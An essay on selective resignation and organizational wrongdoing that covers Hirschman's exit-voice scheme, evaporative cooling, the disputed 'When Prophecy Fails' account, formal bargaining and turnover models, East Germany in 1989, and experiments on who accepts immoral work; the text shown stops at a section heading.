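# When objectors leave: selective resignation, organizational wrongdoing and AI workforces

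## Exit, voice and the effect of who leaves

Selective exit happens when people who object to an organization's conduct leave at a higher rate than their colleagues. The remaining staff may then be more willing to go along with that conduct than the full staff was, even though the leadership fired nobody and no one who stayed changed their mind.

Suppose ten people in an office write safety reports on elevators. In the spring, their manager tells them to record inspections that nobody has carried out. Seven sign the reports. The other three refuse, argue with the manager without success, and resign, one each in May, July and October. The share of objectors falls from three in ten to two in nine, then one in eight, then none in seven. By November the manager gets a signature on every report he asks for, although the seven remaining employees are behaving just as they did in the spring.

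### What a leadership learns from exit and from voice

The terms "exit" and "voice" come from the economist Albert Hirschman's 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, about how people respond when firms, organizations and states decline. Dissatisfied customers, members or citizens can leave (exit), or they can stay and try to change things through complaint, argument or protest (voice).

A manager learns from exit that something is wrong and roughly how much disruption it causes, such as three posts to fill, but he learns much less about what the problem is. Most people who leave aren't trying to improve the organization by leaving, and a resignation over false reports can look just like one over pay. With voice, the manager also learns what the problem is. An objector who complains that nobody inspected the elevator on Mill Street gives him a fact he can act on, although in this office he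 already knew it and would rather not hear it again.

Voice is also harder than exit. It takes time and nerve, it can bring retaliation, and it often needs other people to join in, whereas anyone can resign alone. Hirschman concluded from this that people complain less where leaving is easy, as the political theorist Mónica Brito Vieira explains in *The Great Wall of Silence*, an article that reworks his scheme for authoritarian regimes. Yet Hirschman also thought that voice has little influence unless exit is possible, since a manager can safely ignore a complaint from someone who cannot leave.

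Hirschman explains who leaves first by distinguishing a rise in price from a fall in quality. If a school raises its fees, the first families to leave are those who barely thought it worth the old fee. If the teaching gets worse instead, the family that cares most about teaching loses the most, and it may leave first if a better school is within reach, even though it had valued the old school more than anyone. That family would also have complained hardest. The manager's order affects the office like a fall in quality. Pay and hours stay the same, so the seven have lost little, but for the three it has become a different job. When the three leave, the silence is twofold, as Brito Vieira puts Hirschman's point. The people who would have spoken have gone, and those still inside have lost their most articulate members.

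Hirschman uses "loyalty" to mean an attachment to the organization that makes leaving more painful and so delays it. Because people who put off leaving have more time to complain, he expected more voice where there was more loyalty. An objector with twelve years in the elevator office might argue until the following spring before giving up. Loyalty can also keep people from ever leaving, as it may have done with some American officials who stayed in their posts during the Vietnam War. Brito Vieira doubts that loyalty reliably produces voice. Where an organization expects deference, or has secured a member's loyalty with a senior position, the loyal member may stay silent and hope that things improve.

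Hirschman continued to revise the scheme, adding new economic arguments in favor of voice, and others have since turned it into formal models. The larger difficulty here is that he was writing about decline, which leaders mostly want to reverse once they know about it. The manager in the example ordered the falsification himself, so he already knows about it, and the resignations remove an obstacle for him.

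### Evaporative cooling

Hirschman worried that an organization that loses its critics will fail to recover. *Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs*, a blog post by Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), argues that their departure also shifts the group's average opinion, because their views no longer count toward it.

The name comes from a laboratory technique for cooling a cloud of atoms. Physicists trap the cloud behind an energy barrier a little higher than the atoms' average energy, so that only unusually fast atoms escape. Each one carries away more than the average energy, so the remaining atoms are colder.

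In a group under strain, the doubters correspond to the fast atoms. Suppose that the ten people in the elevator office are rated from 0 to 10 on their willingness to sign false reports, and that the three objectors are at 1 and the other seven at 8. The average is 5.9. When the three leave, it rises to 8, although no one has become more willing. This rise follows from arithmetic alone, and it happens whenever the people who leave are less willing than the average.

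Yudkowsky added a second step that, unlike the first, depends on psychology and for which he conceded the physics offers no analogy. Once the moderates leave, the remaining members argue only among themselves, the undecided hear one side, and individuals may then become more extreme. He also thought that an outspoken dissenter protects milder ones. A colleague with a moderate complaint does not stand out next to someone who disagrees with everything, but when that person leaves, someone else becomes the one who stands out. This would help explain the July resignation in the elevator office after the one in May, though Yudkowsky offered the idea as a theory of moderating internet forums, and it had not worked especially well for him in practice.

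His cases are thin. One is the split in Ayn Rand's Objectivist movement after her affair with Nathaniel Branden came out. A substantial part of the membership followed Branden, and the institute that bears Rand's name was "reportedly" more fanatical afterwards. Another is a mailing list he belonged to, where a small faction insulted every libertarian until most of them left and most of the rest stopped posting. He gives no measurement of anyone's views before and after in either case. But the post began with a much better-known case that seemed to rest on careful observation.

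### The doomsday group of 1954

Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago, believed extraterrestrials had told her that a flood would devastate North America on December 21, 1954, and that flying saucers would collect her followers beforehand. The psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter joined the group under false pretenses, along with several paid observers, and published *When Prophecy Fails* in 1956. By their account, when the prophecy failed, the committed members believed more firmly and looked for converts. The book's explanation, which became famous as cognitive dissonance, was that people who have given up jobs and property for a belief cannot bear to find it false, so they look for ways to support it.

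On that reading, the group grew more fanatical because its individual members did. Yudkowsky suggested that the group's average conviction could also have risen because the skeptics left first, without anyone's beliefs changing. The book describes one member who walked out as soon as the saucer failed to land, and he thought this was unlikely to be an average member.

It now looks doubtful that there was a lasting rise to explain. For *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”*, Thomas Kelly (2025) went through Festinger's papers at the University of Michigan, including a newly unsealed box of transcripts, telephone logs and research notes. He found that the group had been recruiting well before December, through letters to editors, a planned book and long sessions with visiting teenagers, so the burst of publicity afterwards was not clearly an increase. He also found that the researchers did a good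 deal to produce what they observed. Martin treated Riecken as a spiritual figure, "Brother Henry". On the night itself, Riecken mocked her first attempt to explain the saucers' absence and walked out of the house. Charles Laughead, her chief follower, went after him, and Riecken asked for help with his doubts. Laughead replied at length that he had given up too much to doubt. Riecken then went back in and announced that his own doubts had vanished. Martin wrote the message that became the group's rationalization only after this announcement. It said that the group's light had persuaded God to call off the flood.

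The renewed belief lasted only days. By Christmas, one of the paid observers saw no leadership or recruiting in the group. In 1955 Martin told the editor of a UFO magazine that she had not really expected the saucers to pick her up physically, and the group dissolved.

This criticism does not undermine the evidence that people left, which Kelly also uses. Of the thirty-three people who attended meetings in East Lansing, Michigan, *When Prophecy Fails* classed only eight as heavily committed, with seven somewhat doubtful and eighteen who could hardly count as members. A new follower the book calls Manya went for a drink with her boyfriend after the first disappointment and never came back, and several others drifted off or broke the group's curfew before the final deadline. This is roughly the order of departure that evaporative cooling requires, but the hardened remnant is missing. Martin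 and the Laugheads did go on to study alien messages together in Latin America, but this core of three had been devoted before, and they made no effort to spread the prophecy again.

Some readers dispute parts of Kelly's case, though their objections don't re-establish the claim that the members who remained became more committed to the prophecy. The historian Aaron Gulyas, quoted in The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off*, thought Kelly should have paid more attention to how Martin's and the Laugheads' commitment to UFOs deepened after the prophecy failed. Kelly's paper already answers that a general belief in UFOs does not count as persistence of this particular prophecy. Kelly also charges that Festinger and his colleagues knew their central claims were false. A commenter in *Debunking When Prophecy Fails*, a forum thread that suggests revisiting Yudkowsky's post in light of the paper, saw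 little evidence for that charge, since interfering with a group is different from knowingly misreporting it.

Other failed prophecies do not obviously supply an example of a group hardening because its doubters left, either. Kelly cites a 1983 study of a Baha'i group by Balch and colleagues, who found that a failed prediction reduced the group's size, conviction and enthusiasm. If the only change had been the doubters' departure, average conviction would have risen. Something else evidently reduced the conviction of those who stayed by enough to outweigh that effect. Two other studies that Kelly cites found that the Jehovah's Witnesses, whose prediction for 1975 was Yudkowsky's opening example, recruited less successfully after failed predictions, though recruiting is only a rough guide to how firmly the remaining members believed. Kelly also warns that scholars can observe groups that survived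 a failure far more easily than those that fell apart, so the literature will overrepresent groups whose remaining members became more committed.

The arithmetic still holds, but it has lost its most famous illustration. This also shows why we cannot predict what happens to a real group from the arithmetic alone, since a shock that drives out the doubters also affects the people who stay.

### Purge, conversion, silence and hiring

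The elevator manager could have obtained a full set of signatures in several other ways, and someone who saw only the November reports could not tell which he had used.

He could have purged the office by dismissing the three, which would have left the same seven people. But to purge an office, a manager has to find out who the objectors are and then answer for a decision that a court or a newspaper can examine, whereas people who resign identify and remove themselves. The boundary is blurred. A manager who gives three people the worst shifts until they quit has in effect purged them, and the insults on Yudkowsky's mailing list worked in much the same way, though he doubted that the perpetrators had planned the effect. Some governments steer exit deliberately. Brito Vieira cites China's handling of high-profile dissenters as a case where controlled departures relieve pressure from within.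 The distinction between purges and resignations matters for remedies. Yudkowsky's advice to wait until well after an ejection seems justified before ejecting anyone guards against purges, but it would not have stopped the three inspectors from resigning.

Or the three might have stayed and come to believe, by winter, that paper inspections do no harm. This is conversion, and cognitive dissonance is one theory of why it happens. If a researcher surveyed the office in spring and again in November, the average willingness to sign could rise from 5.9 to 8 through either conversion or resignations. To tell which from the surveys, the researcher would have to follow the same individuals, including those who had left.

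The three might instead have stayed, kept their opinion of the reports to themselves, and signed, which would have been harder to detect. Hirschman's scheme has no proper place for people who do this. *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, a reference entry that shares its title with his book, criticizes his three categories more generally for not covering everything dissatisfied people do. In 1974 the political scientist Brian Barry proposed separating two choices that Hirschman had combined, whether to leave or stay and whether to speak or keep silent. This made room for people who are unhappy but stay and say nothing, and for people who leave and speak out about it.

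Brito Vieira goes further and argues that people who stay silent have not always given up. Some decline to speak or take part as a deliberate act, like an inspector who leaves the false reports unsigned on his desk without arguing about them. Others talk a great deal in support of the leadership but leave out what they really think, so nobody, including the leadership, knows how much agreement there is. A silent objector is as good as a willing colleague to the manager while the silence lasts, but the difference is considerable for anyone hoping that the practice will end. If an inspector from the city turns up, three silent objectors can still speak and know which reports are false, while three who have resigned know only what happened before they left.

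Finally, the office might never have employed an objector. If the manager hires only people who seem flexible, or if scrupulous applicants hear about the place and apply elsewhere, he can get his signatures without anyone resigning, being dismissed or changing their mind. The psychologist Benjamin Schneider combined hiring and leaving in his 1987 attraction-selection-attrition theory. People apply to organizations that seem to suit them, organizations choose applicants who seem to fit, and those who turn out not to fit leave, so the members come to resemble one another over time. Selective exit is Schneider's attrition applied to moral objection. Researchers have tested the theory mostly on personality and values, and their tests cannot always distinguish people who left from those who never joined.

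### The four links

The elevator story is persuasive partly because its details are convenient. Resignations leave a real organization more compliant only if four conditions all hold, and each of them can fail.

1. Objectors leave at a higher rate than other staff. In the invented office all three objectors went and none of the seven did. Real people also leave for money, family or boredom, and those with the best prospects elsewhere can leave most easily, whatever their scruples. An objector with a mortgage may stay and keep quiet while a perfectly compliant colleague takes a better job. If both kinds leave at the same rate, the office shrinks and its mix stays as it was.

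2. The replacements are no more scrupulous than applicants in general. A trap in a laboratory does not refill with atoms, but an office hires. If three applicants in ten would object, three new inspectors will include 0.9 objectors on average, where there had been three. Should those leave as well, the next round of hiring brings in 0.27. So the manager does not need to choose his recruits with any cunning, because ordinary hiring wears the number down for as long as objectors keep going. Only an unusually scrupulous set of recruits would restore it.

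3. Those who remain comply more than the full staff did. An objection is not yet a refusal. If the three would have signed under protest had they stayed, their departure spares the manager some arguments and gains him no signatures. The seven may change as well, in either direction. A respected colleague's resignation could make some of them uneasy about signing, or they could find it easier once nobody at the next desk is refusing.

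4. Outside pressure caused by the departures does not offset the loss. Someone who has resigned can go to the regulator or the press with less to fear from the manager, and a firm that keeps losing inspectors may find it hard to hire more. Even quiet departures can force a response when there are many at once, Brito Vieira argues, because they look like general dissatisfaction. Against any such pressure stands whatever the objectors would have achieved by staying, which in this office was three honest reports in every ten.

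## Models of selective exit

The elevator office was small and its people were perfectly predictable. A larger hypothetical organization, in which objectors sometimes give way and ordinary staff sometimes refuse, better shows how fast selective exit works and where it stops.

### A hundred staff

An organization has 100 staff, of whom 20 are firm objectors. Given a wrongful order, each objector refuses with probability 0.9 and each of the other 80 with probability 0.1. Every year, 40% of the objectors and 10% of the others leave. The organization fills every vacancy, and 20% of new hires are objectors, the same share as in the original staff.

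In the first year eight objectors leave (40% of 20) and so do eight others (10% of 80). The sixteen recruits include 3.2 objectors on average, which makes 12 + 3.2 = 15.2 objectors at the start of the second year. In general, if there are O objectors, 0.6 O of them stay. The vacancies number 0.4 O + 0.1 (100 − O), or 10 + 0.3 O, and objectors fill a fifth of these, which adds 2 + 0.06 O. So:

O(next) = 0.66 O + 2

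In this model, an organization that starts with 20 objectors has 15.2 after one year, 12.0 after two and 9.9 after three, and the number eventually settles near 5.9. At that level, about 2.4 objectors leave and 2.4 arrive each year, so hiring keeps the organization from running out of them.

Suppose the order takes five people to carry out, the manager picks them at random, and a single refusal stops it. At the start, the average chance that a staff member complies is 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.74. All five comply with probability 0.74⁵, or about 22%, so the chance of at least one refusal is about 78%. That chance falls to 63% after three years and to about 55% in the long run, with 5.9 objectors.

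Even with no objectors among them, five people who each refuse one time in ten will produce at least one refusal 41% of the time. Objectors had added 37 percentage points to that, and selective exit removes about 23 of those points. The effect also depends on how many people an order needs. After the objectors have thinned out, an order that needs twenty people would still meet a refusal 96% of the time, whereas the chance for an order that needs a single signature drops from 26% to 15%. The calculation assumes that the five people decide independently, but colleagues who talk to one another may not, and copies of one AI model would not.

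If all staff leave at the same rate of 16%, sixteen people leave in the first year, exactly as before, but only 3.2 of them are objectors. Another 3.2 objectors arrive to replace them, so the chance of a refusal stays at 78% permanently. The number of resignations in the first year would not distinguish the two organizations.

Hiring can make the decline worse. If only 10% of recruits are objectors, and objectors again leave at a rate of 40% and others at 10%, the number of objectors settles at 2.7 and the chance of a refusal at about 48%. Even with equal leaving rates, the change in hiring would slowly bring the number of objectors down to ten and the chance of a refusal to 63%.

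### Objectors who stay

The 40% is invented, and the result depends heavily on it. The people who care most about an organization's purpose may object most strongly when it goes wrong and also be the last to give up on it. If objectors leave at 5% a year while the others still leave at 10%, the objectors' share of the staff rises toward a third, although it takes a decade to get halfway there.

| Objectors leaving each year | Others leaving each year | Objectors among hires | Objectors in the long run | Chance of a refusal in a team of five |
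|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16% | 16% | 20% | 20 | 78% |
| 40% | 10% | 20% | 5.9 | 55% |
| 40% | 10% | 10% | 2.7 | 48% |
| 15% | 10% | 20% | 14.3 | 70% |
| 5% | 10% | 20% | 33.3 | 90% |

*Quitting in Protest* (Cameron and de Figueiredo, 2020) models how American civil servants decide whether to resign. In the model, a president can impose a policy on an agency, and an official who cares about policy must either help carry it out or resign. Resigning doesn't stop the policy, because a replacement carries it out. The official avoids taking part, but she loses any influence over what the agency does later. She resigns if the harm of taking part outweighs what she expects to gain from still being there after the next election.

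In Cameron and de Figueiredo's model, the officials who resign are mostly moderates. The model places policies on a line and measures a loss by simple distance, so every official on the other side loses the same amount when a hostile president imposes a policy. But an official who wants large changes has more to gain from a friendly successor than one who wants small changes, so she may wait. As extreme presidents from opposite sides alternate, the moderates resign, and the agency is left with extremists and people who don't care about policy at all. This is close to the reverse of the evaporating atoms analogy, since the strongest objectors leave last.

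This result depends on a realistic hope of new leadership, because an official who expected the same president indefinitely would have nothing to wait for. In the model, officials who stay carry out the policy while they wait, because Cameron and de Figueiredo deliberately left out sabotage. If real objectors wait in this way, the 90% in the last row of the table is too high, and an organization could keep all its objectors and still get its order carried out.

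Poor outside jobs raise a similar problem. Suppose objectors want to leave but few can find other work, so only 15% leave each year. In the long run about fourteen remain, and if they still refuse nine times in ten, the chance of a refusal is 70%. But people who cannot afford to lose their jobs may also be afraid to refuse an order. If these objectors refuse only half the time, the chance falls to 57%, hardly better than if they had been leaving at 40% a year. Good outside jobs might then encourage refusal as well as departure. *We want out/We're staying put* (2021), a blog post about Hirschman's later work, similarly suggests that people under repressive governments may take more risks at home if they know they could get out.

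Where objectors go also matters, because one who leaves may become an opponent who knows how the organization works. *Quitting in Protest, but to Where?*, a 2026 conference summary based on LinkedIn data, reports that policy-motivated federal employees leave disproportionately for non-profits, where they continue to influence policy.

### When departures cost too much

The model has so far assumed that the leadership keeps giving the order whatever happens. Suppose instead that the leadership considers the cost of replacing people. The order causes 0.3 O more departures a year than if everyone left at a rate of 10%. There are six extra departures in the first year, 4.6 in the second, 3.6 in the third and only 1.8 a year in the long run, because fewer objectors remain.

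If the order is worth as much to the leadership each year as replacing four people costs, the leadership loses by keeping it in the first two years and gains from the third year on. A leadership that looks only at this year's budget would withdraw the order, but one that can wait would keep it. Resignations therefore put the most pressure on the leadership at the beginning. If they fail then, later pressure is unlikely to succeed unless it comes from another source.

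Withdrawing the order doesn't quickly repair the damage. If the leadership withdraws it after one year, when 15.2 objectors remain, and everyone then leaves at a rate of 10%, ordinary hiring takes between six and seven years to restore half of the loss.

### Gehlbach's bargaining game

The example treats leaving rates as fixed, but real staff can threaten to leave, and a leadership can offer them something to stay. *A Formal Model of Exit and Voice* (Gehlbach, 2006) turns Hirschman's account into a game between a leadership and the members of its organization. They disagree about a policy x, which can lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Members receive x and the leadership receives 1 − x. If the members leave, they get m and the leadership gets n. Because m + n is less than 1, both sides always prefer some policy to a departure.

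The members move first and decide whether to organize, at a cost w. This is how Gehlbach represents voice. If they organize, they bargain with the leadership and the two sides split the gains from staying together equally, which gives x = (1 + m − n)/2. If they don't, the leadership makes a single offer, and it offers just enough to keep them, x = m. The members then decide whether to stay. Working backward from that last choice, Gehlbach found that members organize when

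w < (1 − m − n)/2

Suppose m, n and w are all 0.2. Silent members would receive 0.2. Organized members would get a policy worth 0.5, or 0.3 after subtracting the 0.2 they spent on organizing, so they organize. Now suppose better jobs raise m to 0.5. Bargaining would produce a policy worth 0.65, or 0.45 after the same subtraction, but silent members would receive 0.5. Members therefore stay silent, and they are better off than when they were organized.

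This clears up a confusion in Hirschman's account, where the option of leaving seemed both to weaken voice and to strengthen it. The option of leaving gives people less reason to organize, but it gets a better bargain for those who have already organized.

The value of n matters just as much for objectors. If m and w stay at 0.2 but n rises to 0.5, departures do the leadership little harm, and bargaining yields only 0.35, which is less than silence once the effort of organizing is counted. Gehlbach's example is Russia in the 1990s, where workers often put up quietly with months of unpaid wages. The arrears were concentrated among dominant local employers who had little to fear from losing staff.

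If loyalty makes leaving more painful in the game, it lowers m, and the leadership can offer less. Members with good outside jobs, for example, received 0.5 without speaking up. If loyalty lowers their m from 0.5 to 0.2, they organize and win a policy worth 0.5, but organizing reduces their payoff by 0.2, so they are worse off than before. If loyalty instead makes it easier to speak up, it lowers w, and members who organize are better off.

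Leaders have an interest in changing these numbers. Gehlbach concluded that a leadership in conflict with its members always gains from making voice harder. It may or may not want to restrict exit, because members who can leave demand more but organize less. A leadership that agrees with its staff may want to keep them. *Federal employee unionization and presidential control of the bureaucracy* (Chen and Johnson, 2014) models American presidents as unionizing federal employees to reduce turnover and so preserve the outlook of agencies that share their views.

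Selective exit cannot occur in Gehlbach's game because nobody ever leaves. The members are identical and everyone knows what everyone else wants, so the leadership always offers just enough to keep them all. Gehlbach acknowledged this limitation and suggested that a leadership facing a mixed membership might choose to let some members leave, perhaps those most likely to complain.

### When a threat to leave works

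*An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics* (Clark, Golder and Golder, 2017) models a citizen's choices after a government has taken something worth 1 from her. She can leave and receive E, accept the loss and receive 0, or protest, which lowers her payoff by c. Clark, Golder and Golder call accepting the loss "loyalty", although they mean only that she puts up with it. If she protests, the government either gives back what it took or ignores her, and if it ignores her, she chooses again between leaving and accepting the loss. The government gains L whenever she stays.

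The protest succeeds only if the citizen is willing to leave when ignored (E > 0) and the government values her continued presence more than what it took (L > 1). With c at 0.2, E at 0.5 and L at 1.5, she protests, the government returns what it took, and she ends up with 0.8. If L is 0.8 instead, the government would ignore her, so she leaves without protesting. Hirschman had suggested that people decide whether to leave by judging whether voice would work. Clark, Golder and Golder argue that he had this backwards, because whether voice works depends on whether the speaker could leave.

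If L is 1.5 but E is 0.9, the citizen also leaves in silence. A protest would have succeeded, but winning would bring her only 0.8. Clark, Golder and Golder find it tragic when wealthy parents who could force a public school to reform send their children to private schools instead. An objector with an excellent offer elsewhere may likewise leave without pressing for a change she could have won for her colleagues. This makes selective exit more harmful than the example of the 100 staff suggests, because the people with the best offers are the ones whose complaints would have carried most weight.

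The elevator manager does not fit this game, because Clark, Golder and Golder assume that L is always positive. A manager who wants signatures may prefer a vacancy to an employee who refuses to sign. In that case, her threat to leave gives her no leverage, however good her other offers are. The threat matters only if she is hard to replace in her other duties, or if her departure would cause trouble outside the office.

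### Can people who cannot leave have power?

Clark, Golder and Golder's game implies that a leadership can ignore people who have no way out, at least if it knows they are trapped. By contrast, the political scientist Leonard Schoppa, whom Gehlbach mentions, argued from Japanese policy changes that reform is likely when very few people leave, because voice is then strong, or when very many do. In between, enough people leave to weaken the protest but too few to force a change.

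The argument about people who stay depends on how they come to organize. Clark, Golder and Golder leave this out, and Gehlbach reduces it to a single cost. When nobody can escape a bad policy alone, everyone has a reason to help resist it, and each person who joins makes joining safer for the next. People who have worked together for years also know whom they can trust, so constrained exit may lower w as well as m. And a leadership that doesn't know how angry its staff are may back down at the first signs of organization, long before anyone could force it to.

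This reply is good where the leadership needs information. The elevator manager already knew that nobody had inspected the elevators, but he might not have known that six people were prepared to refuse together. But people who cannot leave often keep quiet, and constrained exit does not help if fear adds to the difficulty of organizing faster than long acquaintance reduces it.

The case of the 100 staff closely resembles the middle of Schoppa's curve. Six additional departures in the first year are enough to start reducing the number of objectors, but few enough for a determined leadership to absorb.

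### East Germany in 1989

For most of its forty years, East Germany seemed to fit Hirschman's original view that exit weakens protest. East Germans who reached West Germany automatically became citizens and didn't have to learn a new language. As Gehlbach recounts, emigration to the West never fell below 10,000 a year, even after the Berlin Wall went up, and the regime encouraged some of its most vocal opponents to go. After Soviet forces crushed an uprising in 1953, opposition stayed quiet, while unrest periodically broke out in neighboring communist states.

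Then in 1989 Hungary opened its border, tens of thousands of East Germans left through it, and huge crowds of those who had stayed protested in the streets. Some demonstrators chanted "We want out" and others "We're staying here". Activists in Leipzig later explained that the second chant meant, among other things, "you won't get rid of us". Within months the government was negotiating free elections. In *Exit, Voice, and the Fate of the German Democratic Republic*, Hirschman (1993) accepted that exit and voice had worked together to bring down the regime, in a more complicated way than most earlier studies had found.

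He thought the regime's failure to stop the flight revealed a general decline in its authority. People who saw that the police could no longer stop others from leaving might reasonably conclude that the police would not stop a march. The departures may also have shown people how many of their neighbors shared their unhappiness.

Clark, Golder and Golder offer a simpler explanation, that the open border made protest worthwhile by giving East Germans a credible threat to leave. But under Gehlbach's condition, easier exit alone should have made people less inclined to organize, so he needed another change to explain the protests. The Soviet Union had not intervened in Poland or Hungary that year, which made protest look safer, and the East German leadership had begun to find the departures painful. Because so much changed within a few months, this case alone is not enough to show which explanation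 is right.

Comparisons within East Germany are more informative. Pfaff and Kim (2003), cited by Gehlbach, found that more emigration went with more protest where few people had left, but with less protest where many had. *A Little Lift in the Iron Curtain* studies an earlier wave of emigration, which followed a reform that forced the government to issue more exit visas than it wanted to. That wave reduced participation in the 1989 revolution, though the reduction was partly offset because watching others leave made more people want to leave too. This is better evidence than a plain correlation, since the government had not chosen the reform.

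The two findings are compatible if timing matters. People who leave years before a confrontation are absent when it comes, whereas a sudden rush to leave during the confrontation shows everyone that the leadership is losing control. The three inspectors who resigned in May, July and October look more like the people who leave early.

### What the models cannot settle

The models quantify the first three of the four conditions in the elevator story. The fourth, outside pressure, depends on how much the leadership minds losing people and how quickly it feels the loss.

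These models do not establish how often real organizations meet their conditions. In 2000 Dowding and colleagues reviewed three decades of work based on Hirschman's book and, as Gehlbach reports, were disappointed by the empirical support for its arguments. The games help explain why the evidence is hard to interpret. Leaders who fear losing someone may never give the order that would have made her leave, so the most influential people may show no visible sign of their influence. When the citizen in Clark, Golder and Golder's model leaves without complaining, an observer cannot tell whether the government would have ignored her or whether she had a better option elsewhere.

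To choose between the rows of the table, a researcher would need a record of who objected before anyone resigned, the same information about recruits, and some test of whether the objectors would have refused when the order came.

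## Experiments on who accepts immoral work

Laboratory experiments can supply part of that record because researchers can measure people's scruples before offering them work. Schneider, Brun and Weber (2024) did this in *Sorting and wage premiums in immoral work*, using two experiments in Zurich in which people competed for jobs that involved lying and doing harm. The paper also uses a survey and Swiss wage data. A version has since appeared in the *Review of Economics and Statistics*.

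### A market for bad advice

The first experiment had 240 participants. Each session began with a donation to UNICEF for treating children with malaria, and the participants' actions could raise or lower it.

Schneider and colleagues measured aversion to immoral acts with a die game. A participant saw a roll on a screen and reported it to a partner, earning five Swiss francs (about five dollars) plus one franc for each point reported. Someone who rolled a two and claimed a six got 11 francs instead of 7. If the partner believed the lie, the partner earned nothing and the donation shrank by one child's treatment. Participants stated in advance what they would report for each possible roll, so the researchers could see every lie. They classed participants as "immoral" if they lied at least once for profit and never in a way that reduced their own earnings, which 27.5% did. They classed the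 rest as "moral", and nearly all of these had reported every roll truthfully. For simplicity, this section calls the two groups liars and truth-tellers.

In the labor market that followed, groups of six competed over 15 rounds to advise "clients", students the researchers recruited later on campus. Each client chose among ten options without knowing what any of them did. Nine options earned the client a franc and paid for a child's treatment, while one earned nothing and took a treatment away. In some markets the job was to recommend a good option, and in others it was to recommend the bad one, on a form stating that the option "will save the highest number of children". Clients followed 84% of the recommendations.

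In each round, participants either stayed out or named the lowest pay they would accept. A computer hired those who asked for the least and paid them all the same wage. Everyone then saw photographs of the others, with a record of who had worked and what they had earned.

When the advice was honest, almost nobody stayed out, and the liars and truth-tellers asked for the same pay. When it was harmful, the liars applied 91% of the time and the truth-tellers 62%. Staying out meant refusing the work even for 50 francs, the most anyone could ask for, and about one person in six never applied. The liars got work in 76% of rounds and the truth-tellers in 50%. The wage for honest advice settled near 2.90 francs, and harmful advice paid about 2.60 francs more on average. That gap grew over the rounds, although the people staying out could see how much pay they were giving up.

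The sorting was far from complete. If liars made up 27.5% of every market, they would have been about 37% of the people hired to give harmful advice. Most of the harmful advice therefore came from people who had passed the honesty test shortly before.

This experiment tests the elevator office's condition that replacements are no more scrupulous than applicants in general. The recruits were somewhat less scrupulous. If objectors are a fifth of applicants to the organization of 100 staff, but only 65% as likely as others to be hired (the ratio between the two groups in this experiment), they would make up 14% of recruits. If everyone left at the same rate, this difference in hiring alone would slowly lower the chance of a refusal in a team of five from 78% to 70%. If objectors also left at the higher rate used before, the chance would fall to roughly 50% instead of 55%.

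The higher wage costs the leadership money, which puts a little pressure on them and might offset some of the loss of objectors. But the money goes to whoever is willing to do the work. Schneider and colleagues point out that the least scrupulous people gain from everyone else's reluctance.

One weakness is that the game and the job both involved lying for money at a charity's expense, so it is not very surprising that one predicts the other. Brun, Schneider and Weber (2020) also registered this experiment three years after collecting the data, too late for the registration to limit their choice of analysis. They registered the second experiment's hypotheses and analysis beforehand.

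### When staying out prevents nothing

In the first experiment, a person who stayed out might have prevented some harm, because a firm that found no worker sent no advice. The truth-tellers may therefore have been reluctant either because they wanted less harm to happen or because they wanted no part in it.

The second experiment, with 354 participants, separated the two. There were always four jobs, and if people asked for too much, computer workers filled them. In the harmful job, the worker selected a false statement playing down gun deaths among American minors, which people in a later survey would read. She also moved money from Everytown for Gun Safety, a charity, to the National Rifle Association (NRA), which campaigns against gun regulation. She could move 0.60 francs, or pay 0.20 out of her own earnings to move only 0.40. The computer workers always moved the full amount. In other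 markets, the worker selected a true statement and moved money from the NRA to Everytown, and could pay 0.20 to move 0.20 more. A third set of markets had a job with no moral content. Anyone not hired for these jobs moved a LEGO brick for a fixed wage.

Workers could not prevent the harm by refusing the harmful job, but they could reduce it by taking the job. Someone who cared only about consequences should therefore have found the harmful job as attractive as the beneficial one, since she could improve the outcome by the same amount, at the same cost, in either.

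The truth-tellers applied for the harmful job 79% of the time, compared with 97% for the liars. When they applied, they also asked for more money, an average of 1.98 francs compared with the liars' 1.13. They got the job in 44% of rounds, compared with 65% for the liars. The groups did not differ significantly for the beneficial or neutral job. Over the last five rounds, the harmful job paid 0.95 francs, about 1.6 times as much as the beneficial one. One participant asked to drop out of the experiment, knowing that this would not change the donations.

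Schneider and colleagues conclude that people were mostly avoiding personal involvement and, to a lesser extent, weighing consequences, a motive economists call "impure". That seems right but incomplete, because people could have had several reasons to avoid involvement. The job required choosing a false statement, so a person who will not lie would have refused it whatever else it involved. The photographs also made the work visible to others, so some people could have refused out of embarrassment, though in a separate check people from the same pool recognized each other only about 1% of the time. The experiment doesn't separate these motives from a dislike of helping the NRA.

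This distinction affects who resigns. Suppose the elevator manager tells an objector that if she resigns, the next inspector will sign everything. If she cares only about how many elevators go uninspected, this is a good reason to stay and keep filing honest reports for as long as he lets her, but it gives her no reason to stay if she objects to having her name on a false report. People with the second motive leave even when a replacement will do as much harm or more, so their resignations are poor evidence that they expected to achieve anything by leaving. Cameron and de Figueiredo's model assumed that civil servants personally mind taking part, and this experiment is evidence that many people do.

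Among the people hired for the harmful and the beneficial jobs, truth-tellers paid for the better outcome 40% of the time and liars 16%. Applying those rates to the mix of people who took the harmful job, instead of to the whole sample, lowers the share of better outcomes by only about two percentage points. This selection effect is smaller than the difference between the jobs. Workers paid for the better outcome 34% of the time in the harmful job and 17% in the beneficial one, the opposite of what Schneider and colleagues had predicted. They suggest that the harmful job's higher wages made generosity easier to afford, or that people were making amends. After they allowed for wages, the gap shrank to about ten points and was no longer statistically significant. Whatever the reason, some people who accept bad work care how it turns out, so a model that treats everyone who remains as fully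 compliant will overstate compliance.

### Preferences and pay outside the laboratory

A few days before the first experiment, and before anything had mentioned morality, the participants rated how willing they would be to work in 20 industries and for 26 well-known companies. Other students rated how moral each industry and company was. The participants who later lied for profit were relatively more willing to work for those that the other students considered immoral, such as tobacco firms. This partly addresses the concern that the game and the laboratory job were too alike, although the ratings were about hypothetical jobs.

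Schneider and colleagues compared hourly pay in the Swiss Labour Force Survey from 2010 to 2016 with ratings of how immoral each industry seemed, controlling for factors such as age, experience and managerial duties. In the industries they first picked, pay was 14.8% higher for each standard deviation of perceived immorality. They worried that they had unconsciously picked industries that suited their hypothesis, so they asked research assistants who didn't know the research question to choose 50 others. The premium was then 7.4% with ratings by students and 9.1% with ratings by a broader sample of the Swiss population.

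Pay in the weapons and credit industries may be high for reasons unrelated to morality that the survey doesn't record. The wage data fit the laboratory result, but they also don't measure workers' scruples, so they can't show who takes these jobs.

### Public service in India and Denmark

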